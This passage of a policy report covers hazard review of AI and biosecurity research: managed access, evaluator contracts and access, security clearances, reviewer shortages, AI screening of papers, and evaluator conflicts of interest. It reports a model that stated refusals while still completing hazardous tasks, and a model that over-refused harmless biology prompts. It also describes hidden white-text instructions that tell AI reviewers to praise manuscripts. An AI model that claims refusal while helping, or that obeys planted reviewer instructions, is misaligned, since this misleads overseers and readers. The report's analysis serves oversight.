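Developers of biological models also have to decide what to share. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, sorts these tools into four levels of risk. It recommends releasing a tool in full only if it is at the lowest level. At higher levels, users would have to show that they are legitimate, with stricter checks as the risk rises.

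The checks can be lighter if users reach the model through an interface on the developer's computers, where the developer keeps control of it. Carter and Butchello's framework is about tools, but the same reasoning applies to a manuscript. A lab that lets a reviewer read a draft on its own system can see who opened it and close the account later. If the lab emails the file, it has to rely on the reviewer's promise to delete the copy. Neither method stops a reviewer from remembering the main idea, which may be all an expert needs.

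Vetting can take weeks. Biohub, a research organisation that offers biological models online, asks people who want to work with restricted keywords or sequences to fill in a form, and approval may take up to 30 days, according to its *Request for Research Access*. SecureBio first got access to GPT-6.2 Astra only 22 days before its release, so a lab that began vetting a reviewer when the model was ready could easily finish too late. Labs would do better to vet a pool of reviewers in advance.

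University scientists also have little professional reason to adopt these schemes. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary by an academic at the University of Virginia who serves on promotion committees, points out that universities reward publications, open code and open weights. Committees took years to give credit for open software, and most still wouldn't give comparable credit for a restricted release. Somebody also has to pay to run the service, and most academic laboratories could not afford an endowment as Microsoft could.

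The same commentary describes a proposal to sort biological data into five levels, from fully open to tightly controlled. Most data would stay open, and the strictest controls would cover new virus data that could teach a model what makes a pathogen more dangerous. These controls could slow scientists down in an outbreak, when they need to share this kind of data quickly.

### What non-disclosure agreements cover

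AI companies seldom publish their contracts with outside experts. Most of the public evidence comes from evaluators' reports and recommendations, and nearly all of it concerns models rather than papers. Contracts for reviewing a paper may be simpler, because the reviewer doesn't need an account on the company's systems, but there is too little evidence to be sure.

A non-disclosure agreement for a model test usually has to protect both commercial secrets, such as the model's design or release date, and hazardous ones, such as a working method for getting round the safeguards. The company has an interest in keeping both secret, but the public has an interest in knowing that a hazard exists. A contract that applies the same restrictions to both can prevent an evaluator from reporting a general conclusion that would not help anyone do harm.

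When OpenAI invited experts to join its Red Teaming Network in 2023, it told them that projects would typically be covered by non-disclosure agreements or remain confidential indefinitely. An academic who accepts such terms may spend weeks on work that is never published.

Developers' control over the final text varies. SecureBio lets them remove only confidential business information. METR accepted a tighter condition for its August 2025 report on GPT-5 and disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. The disclosure was useful, but readers could not tell from it whether OpenAI had insisted on changes.

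Hurel and colleagues recommend that future contracts require evaluators to destroy the company's data after the work, report security breaches, and tell the developer about any dual-use capability within an agreed number of hours. Evaluators would lose access on a fixed date and would not be allowed to log the model's answers to train a copy. In return, researchers acting in good faith would get some protection from legal liability.

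These terms are reasonable, but most of them protect the developer. The recommended clauses include responsible disclosure agreements but no explicit right for the evaluator to publish a conclusion. The evaluator has a duty to report a dangerous capability to the developer, but to no one else. An evaluator who thought the company was ignoring the report would want the contract to specify in advance whether they could also go to CAISI or UK AISI. A similar clause could let a reviewer of a hazardous paper take an objection to a named official without making the details public.

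### How much access an outside evaluator needs

Companies limit what evaluators see partly to protect their secrets, and these limits can make the results less reliable. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: the model itself, information about it, and time. It finds that outside evaluators often get too little of each. For instance, UK AISI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

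Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for evaluators. At the first, evaluators send the model questions and read its answers, with minimal background information. At the second, they also get substantial documentation and a partial view of the model's internal workings. At the third, they can examine and alter the whole model and receive comprehensive information about how the company built it. The first level may be enough for a minor update, while the third might suit a model with a large jump in ability or a release decision that depends on the evaluation.

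More access mainly reduces false negatives, in which a test misses a dangerous ability. It can also reduce false alarms, because evaluators have time to repeat a surprising result. But it can reveal secrets. At the second level, for example, an evaluator may see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. These probabilities make measurements more precise, but they can also help a competitor work out the model's size and design.

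Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely and think companies can manage the risk with methods that other industries already use. They suggest temporary accounts that expire automatically, records of every file a visitor opens, and rooms where people can read documents but not take them away. A reading room would suit a hazardous manuscript particularly well, since a reviewer needs only a few hours with it. Setting up these measures and supervising visitors takes company staff time.

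Hurel and colleagues held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and drew on 39 experts in all, including some from AI companies. They then rated how much each type of access contributes to each type of security failure. Google supported the project. Some of the ratings are below.

| What the evaluator can use | Theft of the model | Bypassing its safeguards | Accidental exposure |
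|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answers to questions | Medium | High | Low |
| Its internal workings, read-only | High | Medium | High |
| Its internal workings, with power to alter them | Medium | High | Medium |
| Evaluation data and results | Not rated | Medium | High |

They rated the ability to alter a model as the most dangerous kind of access overall. Querying the model and seeing evaluation results were among the least dangerous, though neither was risk-free. Stolen passwords and accounts left open after the work ends make every other risk worse, so routine precautions such as closing accounts on time can help a lab a good deal.

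The last row is the most relevant to papers because an evaluator's findings are a written document. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of accidentally exposing them as high. A lab that carefully protects its model weights may still email around a draft report on the model's most dangerous abilities.

Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are expert opinions. Some of the threats are still hypothetical, and most of the real examples come from settings other than evaluations. The study excludes government testers and open models. It is a useful list of threats to guard against, but it doesn't show how often evaluators leak anything. It gives little support for refusing evaluators access altogether, and Hurel and colleagues argue against blanket restrictions.

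### How security clearances work

Hurel and colleagues also suggest that companies could give evaluators different levels of access depending on their clearance. A clearance partly addresses the risk of leaks because a government has already investigated the person and can prosecute them for revealing classified information.

In the United States, experts can't apply for a security clearance on their own. They need a job that requires access to classified information and a sponsor, which is either a federal agency or a company that the government has approved for classified work. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, finances, foreign contacts, drug use and any criminal record, and investigators check the answers. The main levels are confidential, secret and top secret, and the Department of Energy has its own system for nuclear weapons information. The process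 commonly takes months, and a top secret clearance can take most of a year or longer. A lab that needs a cleared reviewer for a paper due next month therefore has to find someone who already has a clearance.

Even a cleared expert can see only the classified information that their work requires. A virologist cleared for one defence programme has no right to read another programme's intelligence. Classified conversations also have to take place in approved rooms. If the lab has none, its staff may have to bring the manuscript to a government building, where those without clearances can't join the conversation.

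US clearances are generally open only to citizens. The government can grant limited access to a foreigner with rare expertise, but seldom does. The citizenship rule excludes many of the people best qualified to review AI papers, including permanent residents who have worked in American laboratories for years. The NSA's reported proposal would create the same problem for people doing sensitive research on cryptography. Britain also requires a sponsor, and normally expects about ten years' residence for its highest level of vetting.

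A reviewer with a security clearance may be unable to explain a judgement to an author without one. Suppose a biologist knows from intelligence reports that a hostile group has solved every step of a process except one, and the paper under review happens to include the missing step. The biologist can ask the author to delete the paragraph describing it, but giving the reason would reveal what the government knows about the group. Even without a reason, the author can learn from the request which paragraph matters.

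The author then has to either trust the reviewer or ignore the advice. They can't point out a mistake in the reasoning, suggest a smaller cut that would remove the danger, or learn anything that would help with their next paper. Applicants whom IBBIS turns down are better off because IBBIS gives its reasons.

### Cleared reviewers and nuclear weapons

AI companies' dependence on experts with security clearances is clearest in nuclear weapons work. The US Atomic Energy Act treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment it is created, even if a private person creates it. An AI company's uncleared staff therefore can't look up the correct answers to the most sensitive questions or easily tell whether a model's plausible answer is right.

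Anthropic turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear arsenal, and from 2024 government specialists tested Claude models in a secure environment. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that the agency had also given it indicators for telling worrying conversations from harmless ones about subjects such as nuclear power and medicine. Anthropic staff without security clearances were allowed to see the indicators and used them to build a classifier, which sorted conversations with 96% accuracy in preliminary tests.

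The indicators partly avoid the problem of unexplained judgements. The specialists gave Anthropic a rule it could apply by itself, without revealing their secrets. Anthropic could measure how well the classifier followed the rule, but its uncleared staff could not check whether the rule covered everything that mattered.

This evidence is about models. The method would be harder to apply to papers, because nobody can recall a published paper if the indicators turn out to be incomplete. A list of indicators could still help authors decide which manuscripts to send to a cleared reviewer. But the list would have to be vague enough to show to people without clearances, so authors would probably send some harmless papers and miss a few dangerous ones.

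## The shortage of qualified reviewers

Confidentiality agreements and security clearances help only if a lab can find a qualified reviewer. The best reviewer for an AI paper on biology would know how pathogens cause harm, what an AI tool adds to a user's abilities, and what has already been published. Nobody seems to have counted the people who fit that description. Statistics offices don't treat hazard review as an occupation, so they publish no pay or vacancy figures for it. The evidence that reviewers are scarce, for both papers and models, comes mainly from people who do this work or have looked for help with it.

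### Biologists who understand AI

Virologists are not especially hard to recruit. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, an announcement from spring 2025, describes how the organisation recruited 68 contributors to write questions for a test of AI models, after its staff talked to dozens of virologists at a conference and emailed others. Staff later asked some of the contributors whether they used language models in their own work, and all of them said no. Their answers would probably be different now, but they show that expertise in virology and expertise in language models overlapped little when AI companies were already testing models for biological risk.

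AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary on the same test, refers to "a few hundred virologists from top virology programs". It gives no source for the number, and only some of them would know much about weapons or AI. Specialist organisations are growing. Mueller and Donoughe reported that SecureBio's AI team tripled in 2025, but a growth rate doesn't show how many people there are.

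Both kinds of knowledge take a long time to acquire. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) says he spent about 15 years in or near biodefence, first at a university and then working for the US government at the contractor Signature Science. He is now at a school of data science and has spent the past year closely following research on AI and biosecurity. A lab can hire someone with this background, but it can't train someone to that level in time to review next year's papers.

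Many specialists learn to judge dual-use research by working in a formal oversight system, but *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 25 countries have one. The developers of biological models are also concentrated in a few countries. *AI and biosecurity* found that 83% of 59 publications on these models had authors in the United States, the United Kingdom, China or Germany. The shortage may therefore be worse globally than for a large American lab.

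Even well-funded organisations have struggled to find guidance on what to release. Girish Patangay of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropy that builds and funds AI models of cells, told the National Academies workshop in 2025 that the right resources had been difficult to find. "We're new to this space," he said. The initiative eventually brought in outside experts and wrote a risk framework for all its large biological models. Few university laboratories could afford to do the same.

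Even well-funded, experienced institutions can have trouble deciding what to release. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory does biodefence research for the US government and already reviews its projects for dual-use risks. Jim Brase, who works there, said the laboratory still lacked the tools and policies to make consistent, defensible decisions about releasing data and models. New reviewers would face the same difficulty, so hiring more people would solve only part of the problem.

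Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan, one of the first members of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, said that, in his opinion, most people who do biosecurity review at the publication stage "don't know, really, what the concerns are". He also said that, like most biologists, he had never heard of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, until he joined the board.

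*AI and biosecurity* made a similar point about models in 2024, listing developers' lack of biosecurity expertise among the reasons why voluntary risk assessment would not be enough. This too was a judgement rather than a measurement. The article also identified a promising source of reviewers. Some experts have spent years assessing proposals for experiments that might make pathogens more dangerous, and could apply that experience to AI, though they would still need help to understand what a model can do.

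People at the workshop disagreed about who should have the expertise. Brase warned that government funders may lack it and will look to research institutions for advice. Patangay thought researchers understood their own models better than funders could. Imperiale agreed that researchers are experts in their work, but said they tend to be optimistic about its value and often miss the risks. If all three are right, neither funders nor researchers can review the work adequately alone.

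### Security specialists

AI labs are better placed to find reviewers in cybersecurity than in biosecurity because they are software companies and already employ people who can find and fix flaws. However, workforce figures for the whole cybersecurity field would be a poor measure of how many people can review hazards, since most of the people counted protect networks and never have to judge an unpublished attack.

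The relevant specialists have narrow expertise. Someone who finds flaws in web browsers may be unable to assess an attack on a cipher, and an expert on ciphers may know little about lattices. Anthropic's researchers ran into this problem when they had to check the attack on the AES cipher. The NSA's reported clearance proposal would exclude many foreign cryptographers, making suitable reviewers even scarcer.

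AI is also increasing the number of findings that someone has to review. OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if, given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target. One flaw that Irregular reported from its tests of the model affected several release lines of a widely used open-source database, including the newest. For each discovery like this, someone has to work out who is affected, whom to tell and when to publish.

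Some of the review work is easier to automate in cybersecurity than in biology. A model that can build a working attack can usually also test whether someone else's works. But it can't determine from the code alone which hospitals still run the vulnerable version or how quickly they will install a patch, so someone who knows the industry still has to judge the timing.

### How many papers someone would have to check

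The volume of research has grown much faster than any pool of experts could. arXiv, where AI researchers post most of their papers, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) attributes part of the recent rise to AI tools that make research faster. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators. On October 1, arXiv temporarily limited how many papers each person may submit while it improves its procedures.

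These moderators are already busy, and most of the papers don't need a hazard review. A paper on the orbits of distant planets, for example, is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. The total number of papers still matters because a person or program would have to check them all to find the ones that need review.

Biology has its own repository, bioRxiv. Richard Sever of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press told the National Academies workshop that bioRxiv and its medical counterpart already screen submissions for dangerous material and review them more closely when the risk appears greater. He said this work needed more resources and a process for "knowing what is something we should worry about".

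Sharma and colleagues tried to find out how much potentially worrying material gets posted. They used a program to search the titles and abstracts of 52,713 preprints that bioRxiv posted in 2024 and 2025 for the names of dangerous agents, certain laboratory techniques and policy terms. The search terms came from the 2024 US policy on dual-use research and the control list of the Australia Group, a set of countries that coordinate their export controls. The search matched 2,361 preprints, or 4.5%.

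The researchers had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, score the 1,000 most recent of these preprints from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine criteria came from the US definition of dual-use research of concern, three covered pathogens that might cause a pandemic, and five, which the researchers devised themselves, covered sensitive technical detail. The model scored each preprint three times, with the criteria in a different order each time. The researchers flagged the 232 preprints that averaged 3 or more on at least one criterion.

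The method flagged 23% of 1,000 preprints that a search for alarming words had already selected, not 23% of all biology preprints. If the other 1,361 preprints that the search selected resembled these, the method would flag about 550 in all, or 1% of everything posted. Flagged preprints are not necessarily hazardous. One studied how bat coronaviruses might spread to other species, a question that public health agencies want answered.

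Reviewing 550 preprints over two years, at two hours each, would take one expert about a quarter of the working week. That is much less than you would expect from the size of the repository, and bioRxiv could plausibly pay for it, provided the filter finds the right papers.

The study doesn't establish how reliable the model's flags are. Sharma and colleagues had no large group of experts check the scores, so the share of false alarms is unknown. The model was given no methods sections, supplements or code, which is where the most usable details would normally be. Its scores also varied between runs. On a scale where 1 means that repeated runs agree perfectly and 0 means that they agree no more than by chance, the 17 criteria ranged from 0.33 to 0.80, and none quite reached the usual standard for firm conclusions. A second model, with openly available weights, gave the same preprints average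 scores about one-sixth as high, so the number of flags probably depends heavily on the choice of model. The paper also gives two of its criteria different names in different places.

The researchers sensibly checked the keyword search by having a model score a random sample of 500 discarded preprints, which averaged only 0.02 out of 5. The search clearly discards little worrying material, but 500 is a small sample for finding rare cases. Even if none of the 500 deserved a flag, up to about 0.6% of the discarded preprints, or 300 papers, still could. A keyword search would miss a hazardous paper that avoids the usual vocabulary.

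### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a repository the size of arXiv receives 40,000 papers a month, of which 1 in 1,000, or 40, are hazardous. Suppose also that an automatic filter catches 90% of the hazardous papers and wrongly flags 2% of the others. These rates are invented but plausible, and they would leave reviewers with about 835 flagged papers to check each month, 36 of them hazardous.

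The filter flags 36 of the 40 hazardous papers and about 799 of the 39,960 harmless ones. Experts therefore receive about 835 papers a month, of which roughly 1 in 23 is hazardous. If each paper takes two hours to review, reviewing them all takes about 1,670 hours, the work of about ten full-time reviewers.

The result is far more sensitive to some of these assumptions than to others:

| Assumption changed | Papers sent to experts | Hazardous papers among them | Full-time posts |
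|---|---|---|---|
| None | 835 | 36 | 10 |
| Filter wrongly flags 0.5% | 236 | 36 | 3 |
| Filter wrongly flags 5% | 2,034 | 36 | 24 |
| 1 paper in 10,000 is hazardous | 804 | About 4 | 10 |

Nearly all of the reviewers' work comes from harmless papers that the filter flags by mistake. If hazardous papers were ten times rarer, experts would have almost as much to read, but they would see more than 200 harmless papers for every hazardous one, and few people would stay alert for long. Improving the filter is therefore at least as useful as hiring more reviewers.

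Even ten reviewers could be hard to find, because they would need specific expertise. The flagged papers might cover viruses, toxins, ciphers and industrial control systems, and no one is qualified in all of these. A repository would more likely need dozens of part-time specialists, many of whom already have demanding jobs.

Two hours is also only enough to dismiss a false alarm or confirm a problem. Microsoft and its partners spent well over a year deciding how to publish their toxin paper. If each of the 36 hazardous papers needed just 100 hours of further discussion, that would add 3,600 hours a month, or about 22 more posts. Most of the reviewing time would then go to those few papers.

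The numbers for a single AI lab are far smaller. At these rates, a lab that published 50 papers a month would have about one flagged. Its papers may be riskier than average, but even if 1 in 50 were hazardous, the filter would flag only about two a month. The lab can easily pay for those reviews, but it may not have the right specialist at short notice, especially if no one on its staff knows the paper's subject. It also needs the same specialists to assess its models, and assessing one model can occupy several of them for weeks. A pool of reviewers vetted in advance would help such a lab more than another full-time reviewer.

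### What the Virology Capabilities Test measures

If experts are scarce, AI models might do some of their work. The best-known evidence that models have the necessary knowledge is the Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio recruited 68 virologists for the test, which evaluates models rather than papers.

The contributors averaged nearly six years of research experience. They wrote more than 500 questions based on problems from their own laboratories, such as an experiment that had failed for no obvious reason. Other experts reviewed each question without knowing who wrote it. SecureBio then removed any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web. This left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image.

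Virologists averaged 22.1% on the test, answering only questions in their own areas of expertise. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test in 2025. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% in SecureBio's assessment before its release, not counting questions the model refused to answer.

A competent virologist can get only 22% on questions about their own speciality because each correct answer represents a consensus among a few virologists. SecureBio concluded that individuals are worse than expected at guessing that consensus. Models may do well because they draw on the views of many specialists, and a panel might do better than its individual members for the same reason. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025) records a $37,000 grant to study how groups of experts perform on the test. The low individual scores are a good argument against relying on a single virologist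 for hazard review.

The test score is a weaker argument for relying on a model. SecureBio says the test "does not measure hazardousness per se". The questions cover standard, everyday research methods, and SecureBio left out some material because it was too hazardous. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used a 279-question version that omits the questions requiring images. It likewise treats the score as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

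A person who takes the test knows that something has gone wrong and has to explain it, whereas a hazard reviewer has to notice that one paragraph, in a paper that seems to have nothing wrong with it, would solve a problem for an attacker. That judgment depends on what other papers contain, what attackers have been unable to do so far and whether defenders could respond. Often there is no agreed answer to check the reviewer's verdict against. A model could score 100% on the test and still be poor at reviewing hazards, though it would be very useful for looking up techniques and related work.

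SecureBio's biologists found in the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that the model gave experts meaningful help with dual-use tasks but that human input was still necessary. They were assessing how well the model helped with research, so the finding is only indirect evidence about its usefulness for reviewing papers.

### AI as a hazard reviewer

A commercial model may refuse to discuss a hazardous manuscript. BioTIER is a set of 542 biology prompts that measures whether models refuse hazardous requests and answer harmless ones. According to SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless and borderline prompts on October 29, 2026. A week later it answered 56.7%, apparently because Anthropic had adjusted its filters. The model refused about 99% of the hazardous prompts throughout.

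These safeguards make sense for the public, but they hinder a journal that wants to screen papers, because the model would be least helpful with the papers that most need screening. The model also refuses too many harmless questions for a refusal to serve as even a crude warning. Results for the same paper could also change from one week to the next. An AI lab can avoid these problems by using an internal version of its model without the filters, but journals and universities would need special access from the developer.

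Of the studies described here, Sharma and colleagues' comes closest to a 2026 trial of AI as a dual-use reviewer, but it had no expert verdicts for comparison. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), a study of ordinary peer review, found that models missed errors, gave inflated scores and described figures they had not been shown. Inventing a figure would be a serious fault in a hazard review, where a reviewer's objection can delay a paper for months.

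*Pre-review to Peer review* (2025) found a weak correlation (0.15) between models' scores and those of human reviewers. The models rated papers 3 to 5 points too high and were almost always confident. However, their scores matched what happened to papers after publication better than they matched the human scores, so part of the disagreement may reflect the human reviewers' mistakes. The study recommends using models for early screening rather than final decisions. Newer models may well do better, but leniency would be more harmful in a hazard review than in an ordinary one, because a missed danger can't be corrected after publication.

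Authors can also try to manipulate an AI reviewer. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) cites manuscripts from at least 14 institutions that contained instructions for AI reviewers to be positive, hidden in white text on a white background. An author who wanted to avoid a long hazard review could use the same trick. A journal can guard against this version of the trick by extracting the text and having a person or program check it for instructions before the model reads it.

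To keep manuscripts confidential, the same paper proposes running its three AI reviewers on the journal's own computers, using models whose weights anyone can download. The manuscript then never goes to an outside company, which would suit hazardous papers, for which every extra copy is a risk. A journal that hosts a model can also choose one that refuses less often, although it would have to protect that model from misuse. The journal might also have to accept a less capable model. The two models' scores on the bioRxiv preprints differed widely, which is a reason to test any replacement carefully.

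For now, AI is probably most useful as a first filter and a research assistant, with an expert reading the papers it flags and a random sample of the rest. Without the sample, nobody would learn about the hazardous papers that the filter misses.

A better trial would have current models and panels of experts review the same manuscripts independently. Some of the manuscripts would have to be ones that specialists already consider hazardous, and the organisers would need to guard that collection closely because attackers could use it to find dangerous research. The measured rates could then replace the assumed 90% and 2% in the calculation above.

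## Conflicts of interest among reviewers

A reviewer has a conflict of interest when a private stake gives them a reason to prefer one conclusion, whether or not they act on it. Such conflicts are hard to avoid because reviewers are scarce. The pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with AI companies' own staff and contractors, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a proposal for how outside bodies should check AI systems. Most of the evidence about financial conflicts concerns assessments of models rather than papers. The best-documented conflict in reviews of papers is co-authorship.

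### How reviewers acquire a stake

A company that pays for an assessment usually also chooses the assessor, and that choice is probably a bigger problem than the fee. A price agreed in advance doesn't depend on the findings, but the company can respond to a harsh report by hiring someone more lenient next time. An unpaid evaluator faces similar pressure, because the company can refuse access to its next model.

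Grants can create a less direct conflict of interest. A company may fund one part of an organisation while another part tests its models, and the testers may worry about their colleagues' budget. Working relationships can also create conflicts. Mueller and Donoughe report that SecureBio gave AI developers training datasets and lists of dangerous biological topics, which the developers used in designing several leading models. If SecureBio later tests one of those models, it is partly checking its own work.

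Evaluators may also own shares in AI companies. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that some evaluators used to work at these companies and often can't sell their equity for a certain period. Others may hope to work for a company they now evaluate. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, describes a revolving door between evaluators, AI companies and the charities that fund safety research. The chief executive of the evaluator Guidelight previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, a grant-maker. People also gain useful expertise through such careers, so banning former employees would worsen the shortage of experts.

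Co-authors have a different stake, because they get credit only if the paper appears. SecureBio staff helped write the novice-uplift paper, and employees of DNA synthesis companies helped write Microsoft's toxin paper. The synthesis companies also had a reason to want a delay, since the paper exposed a weakness in their screening. Outsiders cannot tell which interest was stronger. A lab can easily avoid relying on co-authors alone by asking one non-author expert to read the final draft, and naming that person.

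### SecureBio and the OpenAI Foundation

SecureBio has two divisions. Its AI division tests models from many companies, including OpenAI. Its detection division is building a system to detect outbreaks early by sequencing the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs, without deciding in advance which pathogens to look for. In August 2026 the OpenAI Foundation gave the detection division $17.2 million.

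The foundation and the company are separate organisations, but the foundation's endowment is a stake of about a quarter in the company, and their boards are almost identical. The conversations that led to the grant began in May 2025 with Yo Shavit, who then worked on national security policy at the company and later moved to the foundation. When the head of the detection division told his team about the first call, their main response was that OpenAI could start by not making models that could help cause a pandemic.

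OpenAI, the company, also covered the costs of SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5, for which SecureBio had access to the model from April 2 to April 9, 2026. The leaders of the AI division knew that the foundation had by then given months of encouraging signals about the grant but no answer.

SecureBio's head of detection publicly defended the grant when SecureBio announced it. The grant gives neither OpenAI nor the foundation any formal control over what SecureBio staff say about models. SecureBio's detection and AI divisions have separate leaders and budgets, and the grant money is in an account that pays only for detection. Detection staff do not review the AI division's reports before publication. The foundation insisted that none of the money go to AI work. The head of detection thought the best evidence of independence was the GPT-5.5 report, which documented several concerns and which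 the AI division published while the grant was pending.

The main concern was that the model sometimes appeared to refuse a dangerous request and then helped anyway. SecureBio found this in a test where the model carries out steps of a protein-design project that could be misused. The model would decline, offer a safer alternative, and continue until it had solved much of the original task. On one task, it stated a refusal in every run but still earned marks. It also wholly or partly refused 23% of attempts at a task on evading DNA screening, but usually submitted a partly correct answer in those attempts.

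The head of detection saw risks in the arrangement. He thought a direct instruction to go easy on OpenAI was unlikely, and worried more that SecureBio would gradually become more lenient without anyone asking. He also thought payment for assessments was a closer tie than the grant, because no separation between divisions protects the evaluators from it. He worried most that companies decide who gets access and on what terms. He promised that if anyone used the detection money to pressure the AI division, he would object publicly and, if necessary, resign.

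One forum critic replied that it is bad for evaluations to depend on payments from AI companies, and that admitting this does not make it better. The critic argued that OpenAI could have shown real respect for SecureBio's independence by giving it a multi-year grant, so that it would not soon need to ask for more. The critic also doubted the value of a promise to resign, since a less scrupulous person could take the job, and asked whether the AI team had volunteered its support for the grant or merely given the expected answer.

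The head of detection replied that his division had asked for only one year of money, which might have been a mistake. He said the AI team had repeatedly encouraged him to accept. He estimated that turning down money connected with OpenAI would have delayed the detection work by about six months. Turning down all money connected with AI companies, including donations from Anthropic employees, would have made it extremely hard to raise any money.

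The critic makes a good point about a longer grant. An organisation that must reapply next year has to consider the funder's opinion now, even with separate bank accounts. But the critic's broader complaint applies to nearly every evaluator, and SecureBio disclosed more about its position than most do.

### How much one critical report can show

The criticism in the GPT-5.5 report is strong evidence that the grant has not silenced the evaluator, but weak evidence that the evaluator has not gradually become too lenient. Suppose an evaluator free of influence would publish such a criticism 90% of the time, and one silenced by the grant would do so 10% of the time. If both seemed equally likely beforehand, publication raises the chance that the evaluator is free of influence from 50% to 90%. If the alternative is instead an evaluator who has become slightly too lenient and would still publish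 60% of the time, the chance rises only from 50% to 60%. These percentages are invented, but any realistic ones would show the same difference.

Drift would also be more likely to affect a report's wording than its measurements. The GPT-5.5 report's opening summary describes the model's refusals as "relatively robust" and adds that users could weaken them by rephrasing requests. The summary does not mention that some refusals contained answers; the report discloses this only later. The omission could have an innocent explanation, such as the small number of tasks, but readers could not tell whether the report had been softened.

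Later reports give slightly more evidence of SecureBio's independence. After GPT-5.6 Sol's limited release in June 2026, SecureBio published its finding that the model refused only 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%. In the same report, SecureBio thanked OpenAI's safety team for the opportunity to test the model. In November, after the grant, SecureBio told OpenAI about the missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra and later published the numbers. But all three critical findings concern faults that a company can repair by adjusting its safeguards. It would be a harder test of independence if SecureBio concluded that OpenAI should not release a model at all, and no such case has arisen in public.

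SecureBio could provide better evidence because it charges for some assessments and does others for free. Someone could compare how it describes similar results for companies that paid and companies that didn't, and outside readers could rate the wording with the companies' names removed. The sample would be small, and the unpaid assessments may differ in other ways, but the comparison would test for drift directly.

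METR's review of an Anthropic risk report is a similar example, and closer to paper review because it concerns a document. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little catastrophic risk through automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this. METR depends on Anthropic for access, which it could have lost. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a METR team was getting employee-like access, so the criticism evidently didn't end the relationship.

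### Evidence from other industries

Paid auditors in other industries have often been too lenient. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities. A bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another, and many risky mortgage securities received top ratings. Koivula and Tlaie cite the earlier case of Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees, and ignored signs of fraud. They add that research on financial auditing finds a systematic bias towards results that please management.

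The best evidence on how much payment arrangements bias reviews comes from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the economists assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also rewarded accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less.

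The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't prove that central payment alone would have worked. The repeat measurements may have mattered a great deal, and they are harder to copy when reviewing a paper, because a second expert may disagree with the first for good reasons. Bias would therefore be harder to catch than in a pollution audit.

Reviewing a manuscript takes much less time than reviewing a model, so few reviewers would depend on the fee. Friendship with the authors or the hope of working with them later is more likely to influence a reviewer of papers.

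### The rules evaluators have adopted

AEF-1, a standard the AI Evaluator Forum published in 2025, requires evaluators to step aside if they or an immediate family member directly own shares in the company being assessed. SecureBio, itself an evaluator, helped write the standard, so evaluators are partly regulating themselves.

SecureBio keeps control of its methods and text. It promises to state in every public report whether anyone paid for the work, and it accepts no money that depends on the results. If it removes material from a report, it also promises to say whether the cuts affect the conclusions, which is particularly useful for hazardous findings because readers can't see the missing passages.

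Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) takes a more commercial approach. Apollo generally asks for a fair market price because it believes evaluation should become an established industry. It too refuses payment that depends on the outcome, and staff with a financial interest in a company take no part in evaluating it. Apollo also refuses any other grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. That rule would have stopped SecureBio from taking its $17.2 million if the money had come from OpenAI itself. It is unclear whether the rule would cover a foundation that owns a quarter of OpenAI, and a good rule should make this clear.

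Apollo's norm for its own publications is to start every new project at the strictest level of secrecy and require staff to justify sharing it more widely. This is sensible for hazardous work, but secrecy can also hide findings that would embarrass a customer.

Each of these rules leaves a gap:

- **Disclosure** tells readers about a conflict but doesn't remove it. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government, treats it as a minimum. Readers also can't tell how far to discount a report because the company paid for it.
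- **A ban on payment for favourable results** stops the plainest form of bribery. The company can still reward a kind evaluator with another contract.
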